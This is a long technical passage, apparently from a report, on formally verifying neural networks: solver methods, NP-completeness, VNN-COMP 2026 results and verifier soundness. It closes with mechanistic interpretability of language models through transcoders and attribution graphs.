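Marabou 2.0, from the same line of work, adds up how badly the current values violate all the ReLU constraints and tries to reduce the total. NeuralSAT uses clause learning, a technique from solvers for Boolean formulas. Once such a solver finds that z1 and z2 cannot both be on when x1 is below −0.5, it can record this and skip every later case that combines these conditions. NeuralSAT pairs clause learning with an abstraction of the network that checks whether a combination is possible, according to its developers' description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines the linear methods with branch and bound, now derives extra constraints from similar implications, so the two families are no longer clearly separate.

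### Zonotopes and star sets

Some tools represent all the values that a layer can take as a geometric shape, and pass the shape through the network. A zonotope is a centre point plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. In the example, the possible pairs (z1, z2) are

x1 · (1, 1) + x2 · (1, −1),

which form a square standing on one corner. Interval bounds would allow the upright square around it, which has twice the area and includes the impossible point (2, 2). A ReLU bends the shape, so the tool encloses the result in a new zonotope, with one more vector for each undecided unit. For the example this gives 3 as the upper limit on y, the same as the linear bounds.

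A star set also allows linear inequalities on the coefficients, so a tool can cut the shape exactly along z1 = 0 and follow both pieces, but it then has more shapes to track. Among the tools in the competition report, nnenum switches between coarse and exact shapes as a problem requires, and NNV can construct the complete set of inputs that violate a property.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

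None of these methods is fast on every network, and there is strong reason to think no method could be, because deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a linear specification is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, but a fast algorithm for finding one would also lead to fast algorithms for thousands of other problems, and nobody has found a fast algorithm for any of them.

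The proof turns a Boolean formula into a network. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use an example that amounts to

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D).

The task is to find true or false values for A, B, C and D that make all three clauses true. Give the network one input per variable, a, b, c and d, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not A" becomes 1 − a. The clause "A or B or C" becomes

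1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c),

which is 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The network adds up the clauses. With b = c = 1 and a = d = 0 the total is 3, so those values satisfy the formula. With every input at 0 the total is only 2, because the first clause fails. Asking whether the network can output 3 is the same as asking whether anything satisfies the formula.

The inputs of a network are real numbers, however, and something has to stop a solver from choosing a = 0.5. Sälzer and Lange add two units per input and require

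ReLU(1/2 − a) + ReLU(a − 1/2) = 1/2.

The left side is the distance between a and 1/2, so the equation holds only when a is 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange point out that the original proof by Katz and colleagues used a different check, which accepts every value between 0 and 1. The theorem still holds after the proof is corrected. The problem is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

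The hard part is finding the right combination of on and off units. Once that combination is fixed, the network is affine, and linear programming can check for a counterexample in polynomial time. With k undecided units there are at most 2^k combinations, so if k is bounded by a constant, the whole problem takes polynomial time regardless of how many settled units the network has.

The number of undecided units depends on the domain as well as the weights. In the example, if x1 is between 0.5 and 1 and x2 is between −0.4 and 0.4, both units are always on, and y is 2x1. Widening a domain can leave more units undecided. Katz and colleagues checked whether a 300-unit collision-avoidance network gave the same advice throughout a small box around a chosen input. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds when each coordinate could vary by 0.01, and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, when each could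 vary by 0.1.

### What attention and layer normalisation add

A ReLU becomes affine as soon as a solver knows whether its input is positive. The operations in a transformer offer no such clean division into cases. An attention score multiplies a query by a key, and both depend on the input. For two numbers q and k between −1 and 1, the tightest linear upper bounds on the product qk are

1 + q − k and 1 − q + k.

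At q = k = 0, both bounds equal 1, although the product is 0. If the solver halves both ranges around zero, the gap there shrinks to 0.25 but never disappears.

Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights by applying an exponential and dividing by the sum. Over scores from −2 to 2, the lowest straight line that stays above the exponential passes through 3.76 at a score of zero, where the true value is 1. The division can loosen the bounds even more. Suppose a head chooses between two positions whose scores both lie between −1 and 1. Each attention weight must then be between 0.12 and 0.88. A solver that bounds the numerator and the denominator separately gets a range from 0.07 to 3.69, although no attention weight can exceed 1. It can get a tighter range by rewriting the weight as 1/(1 + exp(s2 − s1)), where the unknown scores s1 and s2 each appear only once. The looseness therefore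 depends partly on how the tool formulates the operation. The attention weights then multiply vectors that also depend on the input, which adds another round of products.

Layer normalisation has a similar problem with its divisor. For example, a vector might hold two numbers, each between −1 and 1. After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, neither result can exceed 1 in size, before the learned constants are applied. But if the two numbers are equal, the standard deviation is 0 and only the small constant ε keeps the divisor above 0. If ε is 0.00001, a common choice, bounding the numerator and divisor separately allows results as large as 316. The solver then has to draw the next layer's lines over a much wider range.

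Solvers can still split the domain into smaller boxes, where the lines fit better. This may prove a property that holds with some margin, but one that only just holds can remain unsettled no matter how many times the solver splits, as "y is at most 2" did under input splitting. The number of inputs is also a serious obstacle. Ten tokens with vectors of 768 numbers make 7,680 inputs, and halving the range of each once would produce 2^7680 boxes.

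Some verification tools still support transformers. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, a tool based on zonotopes, both return sound bounds for them, although PyRAT's developers claim completeness only for ReLU networks. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, lists transformers among the designs for which few publications exist.

### Training a network to be easier to verify

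If a proof takes too much computation, engineers can change the network instead of the solver. Two networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. When both units of the example network are on, it calculates 2x1 as (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2), and interval bounds put the result between −4 and 4. If the network multiplied x1 by 2 directly, interval bounds would give the exact range, from −2 to 2. Ordinary training doesn't favor the second version, because the training loss depends only on the outputs.

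Interval-bound training supplies such a reason. For each training example, it draws a box around the input and passes the intervals through the network. It then assumes the worst, with the correct class at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit, and calculates the error for those scores. The weights are adjusted to reduce a mixture of the two errors:

(1 − κ) × ordinary error + κ × worst-case error,

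where κ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the proof counts. If the correct class still wins under the worst-case scores, the interval bounds have already proved that no input in the box changes the answer, so the network learns to pass a very cheap test. Tighter bounds can take the place of intervals. Li and colleagues point out that the linear bounds in α,β-CROWN are differentiable, which allows training to improve them directly, and they describe another approach in which the verifier's counterexamples go back into the training data.

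Training a network only to withstand attacks does not have the same effect. Wang and colleagues tested a digit classifier trained on deliberately altered images. Attacks failed on 76.5 per cent of the 200 test images, so no verifier could have proved more than that safe. Plain CROWN proved 1 per cent safe, taking about a tenth of a second per image. β-CROWN proved 70.5 per cent, taking about 21 seconds per image. The network was fairly robust, but its weights made CROWN's fast bounds too loose to prove this for most images.

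Engineers can also reduce the number of undecided units directly, by adding a penalty to the training error whenever a unit has a negative lower limit and a positive upper limit. Each unit that becomes stable, always on or always off within the box, can halve the number of combinations left to consider, but it also stops contributing a bend there. If we added 2 to both z1 and z2 in the example, neither could be negative, and the output would be 2x1 + 4 over the whole square. This is trivial to verify, but it no longer has the bends that the two ReLUs produced.

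This is part of the reason such training reduces accuracy. Interval-bound training also penalises weights that cancel each other, even where the cancellation is useful, because interval calculations don't account for it. The network therefore learns less than it could. Dolcetti and colleagues cite a finding that existing methods of this kind raise provable worst-case accuracy but drastically reduce accuracy on ordinary, unaltered inputs.

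## What verification tools can prove today

Developers of neural network verifiers compare their tools every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). In July 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools, and the organisers ran them on the 3,373 problems of the main track. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems (94 per cent), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Most of the problems involve small networks, and many cover only tiny changes to a single picture, so this success rate does not apply to networks in general.

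### Rules and scores

Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, often under two minutes. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing if it stops without an answer or runs out of time. The organisers group related problems into benchmarks and rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. The main track had 24 benchmarks, so a perfect total was 2,400. Because of the rescaling, a benchmark of 12 problems about control systems counted as much as one of 1,080 problems about sentences.

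| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (1st) | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck (2nd) | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT (3rd) | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT (4th) | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple (9th) | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for a counterexample by repeatedly nudging an input in the direction that most worsens the output. If that fails, it attempts a proof with CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting the problem into cases. It found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 per cent as many proofs. Simple attacks therefore find most of the failures in these benchmarks, and more elaborate methods are needed mainly for proofs. The gap in proofs is partly artificial, because some benchmarks leave out problems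 that plain CROWN can solve.

Developers at Stony Brook University built the verifier Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It came second with no penalties, ahead of verifiers that had been in development for years.

α,β-CROWN also won the year before, when Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools on 16 benchmarks in the main track and nine in an extended track. The two years' totals are not comparable because the maximum score depends on the number of benchmarks. In 2026 the extended track had six benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants had voted to include in the main track. α,β-CROWN settled all 245 problems in those benchmarks.

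The participants choose the main benchmarks by vote, and many also propose benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24. Developers can tune their tools to each benchmark, though Ladner and colleagues suggest less tuning in future years. The results are therefore better evidence of what experts can achieve on familiar problems than of what an engineer could expect on a new one.

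### Why parameter count is misleading

The networks in the competition range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. The winner's results on seven benchmarks show how little this number reveals about difficulty:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
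| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 905,000–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 (image classifiers) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG-16 (image classifier) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifying the ACAS Xu networks is now routine, although some queries took days when researchers first verified them. Three tools settled all 186 problems in the benchmark within the limit of 116 seconds each, and α,β-CROWN often needed only about two seconds. Better algorithms and graphics processors each account for some of this improvement. The networks also have only five inputs, which makes them well suited to input splitting.

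The lattice networks have only two inputs. Their largest weight matrices contain millions of numbers, but many are zero. For each specification, a tool must determine whether the single output stays above or below some value when both inputs range from −2 to 2. Five tools answered all 32 problems correctly, even though the biggest network has about 5,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network.

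VGG-16 sorts photographs into categories. Its 150,528 inputs are the colour values of one picture, but some of the 18 specifications allow only a single pixel to change and hold the other inputs constant. Most hidden units then stay close to their values on the original picture, so a solver can show that they stay on or stay off. Such a proof establishes only that changing one pixel of one photograph does not change the label. Other specifications allow every colour value to vary, and α,β-CROWN proved those as well, so how far each value may move matters as well as how many may move.

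The type of operation matters too. No tool proved robustness for any of the 45 problems on the traffic-sign networks. These networks restrict many of their weights and activations to −1 or 1, which saves memory and power. But a tiny change in a unit's input can then flip its output from −1 to 1, and straight-line bounds fit such a jump badly.

The ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites networks to make them harder to verify without changing their outputs. To see how this is possible, take a unit whose input z always lies between 1 and 3. It is always on and outputs z. The expression

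ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2

also equals z, but either of its two units can be on or off, so a solver may have to consider extra cases. On a mixture of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN settled all 120 problems, NeuralSAT 108 and SuperSimple 52.

Training for verifiability has not removed the limit on ordinary image classifiers. One of the 2026 benchmarks uses six convolutional networks trained with state-of-the-art methods for provable robustness. The proposer first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. One network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, correctly classified 83.5 per cent of the unaltered pictures. For 66 per cent of the pictures, the network was right and the solver also proved that changing each colour value by up to 2/255 of the brightness range could not alter the answer.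 A wider version of the network correctly classified 85.4 per cent, but the solver proved this robustness for only 60.3 per cent and ran out of time on 14.3 per cent, some of which may well be safe.

### What was proved about the vision transformers

The competition's vision transformers classify the same kind of picture, 32 pixels on each side. One has two layers and cuts the picture into four patches, and the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. Each layer has three attention heads. Their designers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is affine at run time because it uses constants saved from training. This removes the input-dependent divisor that makes language models harder to verify. The two networks classify only about 60 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly.

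Every specification takes one picture and lets each colour value change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The designers removed pictures for which a strong attack had found a counterexample, and those that a method similar to plain CROWN could easily verify. They kept 100 pictures per network and set a limit of 100 seconds for each. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70. The winner therefore left more than a third of the problems unsettled, even though the networks had only two or three layers of attention and no layer normalisation, and each colour value could change by only one step.

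ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, got the highest score on this benchmark, reporting proofs for all 200. The competition accepts a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the designers had already removed the pictures with known counterexamples, so a program that printed "proved" for every picture would also have got full marks. On CIFAR-100, where the networks are more conventional, ACT proved 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT may have an unusually good method for transformers, but its result needs independent confirmation because the competition could not have detected an error.

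ACT's results on another benchmark raise some doubt about its reliability. The benchmark tests a digit classifier on images that a second network has distorted, and eight of its 72 properties have counterexamples. ACT found a counterexample for one of these and received penalties on the other seven. The published totals do not separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples, and the penalties do not prove that ACT overclaimed on the transformers.

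### Sentence classifiers and language models

The safeNLP benchmark brings verification closer to language, but its proofs cover only a very small network. A language model called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A separate classifier with 30 inputs, 128 ReLU units and two outputs then sorts the embeddings. One version of the classifier is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. The file given to the verifier contains only the classifier, so the proofs don't cover Sentence-BERT.

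The designers generated variations of each sentence that were supposed to keep its meaning. They changed characters and words automatically, and used another language model to rewrite whole sentences. They then computed the smallest box containing the embeddings of all the variations. The specification requires the classifier to give the correct label at every point in the box.

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 problems, and 662 of them, or 61 per cent, had counterexamples. This is a poor result for the classifiers, because their designers had trained them specifically to resist attacks inside such boxes. However, a counterexample here is a list of 30 numbers, which need not correspond to any sentence. A proof is limited in a similar way, since it does not cover a rewording whose embedding falls outside the box.

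Work on proofs inside a language model is at an early stage. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves statements about individual attention heads in BERT-tiny, a miniature version of Google's BERT model. One such statement is that a head gives its greatest weight to the same position throughout a set of inputs. This avoids softmax, since the position with the highest score also gets the highest weight. If s* is the position in question, it is enough to prove

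α(i, s) − α(i, s*) < 0 for every other position s.

The method describes a set of inputs with polynomials, which, unlike linear bounds, can represent the product of a query and a key exactly. GPT-2 applies layer normalisation before computing the attention scores, which adds an error term, whereas BERT-tiny applies it afterwards. The experiments examined first-layer heads on three sets of five paraphrases each. The certificates differed between two heads when the input region was shaped by the paraphrases, but were saturated and identical for both when the region was a ball of radius 0.002.

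A certificate of this type concerns where one head looks. It does not establish that the model answers correctly or refuses a dangerous request.

*BlockCert* (2025) works with a much larger model, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, but its guarantee is weaker. The method extracts a replacement for each block of the transformer and measures the error on recorded inputs. It then adds up the errors. If the replacement for block i is off by at most ε_i, and each later block j can enlarge a difference by at most a factor L_j, the final error is at most

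Σ_i ε_i · Π_{j>i} L_j.

Suppose a model has 20 blocks and each replacement is off by at most 0.01. If no block enlarges differences, the total error is at most 0.2. If each block can double them, the limit rises to about 10,500, which is too large to be useful. The limit therefore depends at least as much on how much each block can enlarge differences as on the error of each replacement.

The proof assistant Lean has checked the theorem that combines these numbers, but the errors are measured on recorded inputs, and the limits on the factors are partly assumed. *BlockCert* explicitly states that it offers no formal guarantee for all possible inputs. When an argument combines a formally checked theorem with parts that are only tested, its conclusion is also only tested.

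Somani's certificates for his modified GPT-2-sized model also hold only for a fixed list of prompts. None of these results proves a property of a full language model over a large, open-ended set of prompts.

### Controllers in a feedback loop

A network that steers a vehicle affects its own future inputs. For example, proving property 3 for an ACAS Xu network does not guarantee that the two aircraft avoid each other, because that also depends on how they move and what the networks advise over the following seconds.

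To prove such a result, a tool can start with a set of possible states, calculate the set they could reach after one step, and repeat. The difficulty is that small overestimates accumulate. Suppose a system moves from x to 2x + u at each step, and the controller chooses u = −1.5x. The true next state is 0.5x, so the system settles towards zero. If x starts between −1 and 1 and a tool bounds the two terms separately, it gets

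2x between −2 and 2, and u between −1.5 and 1.5,

for a total between −3.5 and 3.5. After another step its range extends to 12.25 in each direction, although the true state is never more than 0.25 from zero. The tool has to keep track of the connection between the state and the controller's response. CORA, one of the tools in VNN-COMP, follows sets of states in this way and can check, for example, that a car keeps a safe distance for a specified time. A separate competition is devoted to such control loops, and in 2026 four tools, including CORA, worked on its 12 benchmarks.

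An alternative is to prove a statement about a single step that implies something about all later ones. Engineers can look for a Lyapunov function V, which is similar to a measure of energy. If V decreases at every step throughout a region, and the system cannot leave that region, then the system moves towards a resting state. The proof has to establish

V(next state) < V(current state)

for every state in the region except the resting state. This can be an ordinary verification query if the controller, the physical system and V are combined into one network.

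The LSNC-ReLU benchmark does this for a four-rotor drone, in a simplified two-dimensional model with six state variables. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 problems, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. No other tool proved any of them. The benchmark replaces the equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, which makes the problem easier for solvers. The proofs therefore apply to the approximation, and extending them to a drone would require a separate bound on how much the approximation differs from the drone's actual motion.

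Another benchmark, cersyve, uses certificates that label certain states as safe. The solver has to prove that every labelled state satisfies the safety constraints and that the next state will also be labelled. Together these imply safety for any number of steps, provided that the system starts in a labelled state and the model of its motion is right. Three tools settled all 12 problems, six with proofs and six with counterexamples. Unlike most robustness benchmarks, which cover only the region around one sample, this one covers the entire bounded state space, which has two to six dimensions. Such results are among the most useful in the competition because they rule out a failure over a meaningful domain.

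### How far to trust a verifier's answer

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. A claimed proof is much harder to check, and the competition normally accepts it unless another entrant finds a counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that these answers are unsound, but the competition credited the tool with 204 proved properties. On a benchmark of image generators, it got credit for nine, while no conventional verifier proved more than eight.

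NNV and a related tool, n2v, also include a statistical method that scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. The label "proved" in a results table can therefore refer to either a deterministic or a probabilistic guarantee.

Eight of the 13 tools received penalties in the main track. Agate, an early prototype, received 955 penalties, and its developer attributes some of its poor performance to a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. NeuralSAT received 94, 86 on safeNLP and eight on a benchmark designed to expose false proofs. The star-set tool nnenum received 58. These totals include penalties for missing or invalid counterexamples, so they overstate how often a tool wrongly declared a network safe.

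**Benchmarks with known answers** provide a stricter test. The SAT ReLU benchmark turns random Boolean formulas into networks, using a construction similar to the one in the NP-completeness proof. Its designer knows in advance that 50 of the 100 formulas have a solution and the rest do not. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, got all 100 right. Another tool, SuperSimple, received 14 penalties.

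SoundnessBench contains counterexamples chosen to be hard for standard attacks to find. A tool that reports a property as proved just because its search found no counterexample will do badly on it. SuperSimple's attack found none of them, while Vibecheck found 39 and α,β-CROWN found 45. α,β-CROWN's only penalty in the main track was on this benchmark, which its own team had proposed. Giving no wrong answers on such tests increases confidence in a tool, but it cannot rule out a bug that affects some other network.

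Rounding is a further problem, because computers store most fractions only approximately and the order of calculation can change the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the sum rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A graphics processor may add the terms of a weighted sum in a different order from a conventional processor, so an input close to the boundary can be a counterexample on one machine and not on the other.

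Earlier competitions allowed small violations of the specification to make up for this, which could change which property was being checked. The network with two ReLU units from the earlier worked examples never outputs more than 2 when both inputs are between −1 and 1, but with x1 = 1.00005 and x2 = 0 it outputs 2.0001. If the rules tolerate an input that is slightly too large, this is a counterexample to "y is at most 2", even though the property is true. One tool could then prove the property and another refute it, and the organisers would have to accept both answers.

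The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly within the specified domain. The organisers run the network on that input using a fixed version of a standard program on a conventional processor. If the output violates the property, the counterexample is valid and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the input still gets its points, but the other tools lose no points. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a compromise, since the standard program also rounds its calculations.

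Rounding can also undermine a proof. PyRAT's developers claim that it is sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a conventional processor, but few of the other entrants' descriptions include this claim. Rounding is most dangerous when a bound only just clears the limit, and is unlikely to matter when the property holds by a wide margin.

A tool could remove much of the need for trust by producing a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. For the claim that the example network's output is at most 2.5, the proof could list the three cases that a solver needs:

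| Case | Formula or bound for y | Inequalities to add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 negative | y ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | half of x1 ≤ 1, half of −x2 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| z1 and z2 both at least 0 | y = 2x1 | twice x1 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| z1 at least 0, z2 negative | y = x1 + x2 | x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |

The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every input and that each line of arithmetic is correct, which it can do with exact fractions. Its result does not depend on how the solver chose the cases, so a bug in that search could waste time but could not make the checker accept a false proof. This protection would be especially valuable for a tool like Vibecheck, because an AI system wrote most of its code.

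The obstacle is the size of a proof in this form, which grows with the number of cases. β-CROWN can need hundreds of thousands of branches for a single property. NeuralSAT's developers are among those working on ways to generate and check such proofs. The competition does not yet require entrants to supply them, but Ladner and colleagues name this requirement as a longer-term goal.

A checked proof would still depend on reading the specification correctly. Until 2026 the competition's specification language had no well-defined syntax or standard parser, and different tools accepted slightly different versions. Its new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, has a formal grammar. Unlike the old version, it can also describe several networks in one specification, so users can state directly that two networks must give matching outputs on the same inputs.

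## How far a trained network can be inspected and debugged

Verifiers don't use information about what a network's units represent. But anyone who wants to prove something about a quantity inside the network, or to replace the network with a readable program, needs that information. Researchers can now trace many of a language model's individual answers through parts with recognisable meanings. Some of the calculation remains unexplained, though, and the explanation of one answer often doesn't apply to another.

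### Superposition

Inspecting individual neurons in a language model usually explains little, because one neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) attributes this partly to superposition. On this hypothesis, a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

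A layer with only two values can represent three concepts if it gives each one a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

The first value rises for A and falls for both B and C, so it has no single meaning. A later layer can still recover the concepts. To detect A, it takes the dot product of the two values with A's direction and applies a ReLU. When only A is present, the result is 1. The same calculation with B's or C's direction gives −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. When A and B are both present, the values are (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for A and B drop to 0.5. When all three are present, the directions cancel and every reading is 0. The scheme therefore works only if few concepts occur at once.

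### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to undo this mixing. It converts an activation vector x into a long list of feature values a, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the list:

a = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec.

Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on active features. In the example, an autoencoder could use A, B and C as its three features. It would rebuild each concept exactly when it occurs alone, but when A and B occur together it would return only half of the original vector. The missing half is the reconstruction error, and its squared length is a quarter of the original vector's. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives errors of 0.162 and 0.167 on this kind of scale for two autoencoders.

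An autoencoder describes what a vector contains, but not how a layer computed it. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP layer and imitates the layer's output, so it can stand in for the layer, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains. Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, use a cross-layer version. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer k and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

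ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a_k.

Cross-layer transcoders remove many duplicate features. On a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features that activated one another, while the cross-layer version collapsed them into features at the first layer. The shorter chain is easier to read but may be less faithful to the original model, which might actually repeat the step at each layer.

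The largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7 per cent. These errors compound when the transcoder replaces every MLP layer. In that test, the 18-layer model and its replacement had the same most likely next token for only 50 per cent of prompts. The test used prompts for which the original model predicted the correct token with a probability below 80 per cent, so the match rate would presumably be higher on easier text.

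*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) treats this second kind of test as more important, because a replacement should explain the behaviour by itself and respond to changes as the original does. Its subtitle claims that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", which would mean superposition hides less than researchers have assumed.

People name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most, which can lead them to mislabel it. Ameisen and colleagues could check addition features on every pair of numbers in a range, which is rarely possible for other features, and found that they had mislabelled several. One that had seemed to respond to any sum ending in 5 in fact responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during", and no single feature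 was active on all twelve.

### Attribution graphs

With transcoders in place, researchers can draw an attribution graph, which shows how the tokens of one prompt led to one output. They build it as follows:

1. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention weights and layer-normalisation divisors, and hold these fixed.
2. They replace each MLP layer with the transcoder's reconstruction.
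3. At every layer and position they add an error node, a vector equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction.
4. They calculate how much each token, feature and error node contributes directly to each later feature and to the output.

A source feature with activation a_s contributes a_s · w to a target, where w is the weight of the connection between them. Because the attention weights and divisors are fixed, these contributions add up to the target's value before its activation threshold.

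In one example, the model continued the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path goes through features that promote the word's first letter, and the paths meet at features that promote "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues test such explanations by suppressing or boosting features in the original model and checking whether later features change as the graph predicts.

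With the error nodes included, the rebuilt model gives exactly the same output as the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to it. The exact match doesn't show that the transcoder is good, since the error nodes would make up the difference for any transcoder, however bad.

### How much stays unexplained

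Two scores, both defined in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), measure how much a graph relies on its error nodes. Completeness is the average share of a node's incoming influence that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. Replacement is the share of influence that gets from the prompt's tokens to the output without any contribution from an error node.

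Suppose a graph is a single chain of three steps, and an error node supplies 10 per cent of the influence at each step. Completeness is then 0.9, while replacement is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. For a chain of seven steps, replacement would be 0.48. The cross-layer design therefore scores higher on replacement partly because its chains are shorter. For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report completeness scores of 0.80 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 for separate transcoders, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37.

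Later open-source work has done better on smaller models. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, although its transcoders explain only 70 to 80 per cent of the variance in the MLP outputs. A transcoder can also score higher by using more features, which leaves more to read. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, one design had the worst reconstruction error but the second-best replacement score, because it used 452 features per token where the leading design used 360.

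A full graph can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it, and this leaves more of the calculation unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym prompt at four settings, counting everything removed as error:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes circuits built from autoencoder features in which removing the error nodes severely disrupts the model. The errors are also unevenly spread, and they can be concentrated in the unusual inputs that safety engineers most want to understand. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a model refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

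Neither score counts the attention weights that the method holds fixed, so a graph can score well while leaving out the important step. For example, Ameisen and colleagues asked a model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that information had moved from the correct option to the answer, but not why the attention heads had picked out that option.

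Tests on the original model give some idea of how far to trust the graph and the rebuilt model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of disabling the first feature in the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the rebuilt model and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The discrepancies grew over further layers, and the predicted size of an effect could be badly wrong.

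### Training a network to be inspectable

Engineers can restrict a model during training instead of adding a readable layer to it afterwards. Wong, Santurkar and Madry (2021) tried an early, modest version of this in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*. They kept the deep part of a network, which remained as opaque as before, and fitted a new final layer in which each decision depends on only a few of the deep part's outputs. They then tested whether people could use the new layer to predict the model's answers, notice false correlations and explain misclassifications.

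Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI extended the restriction to the whole network in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. They started with a dense (unrestricted) model and gradually tightened the limit until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which discouraged the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

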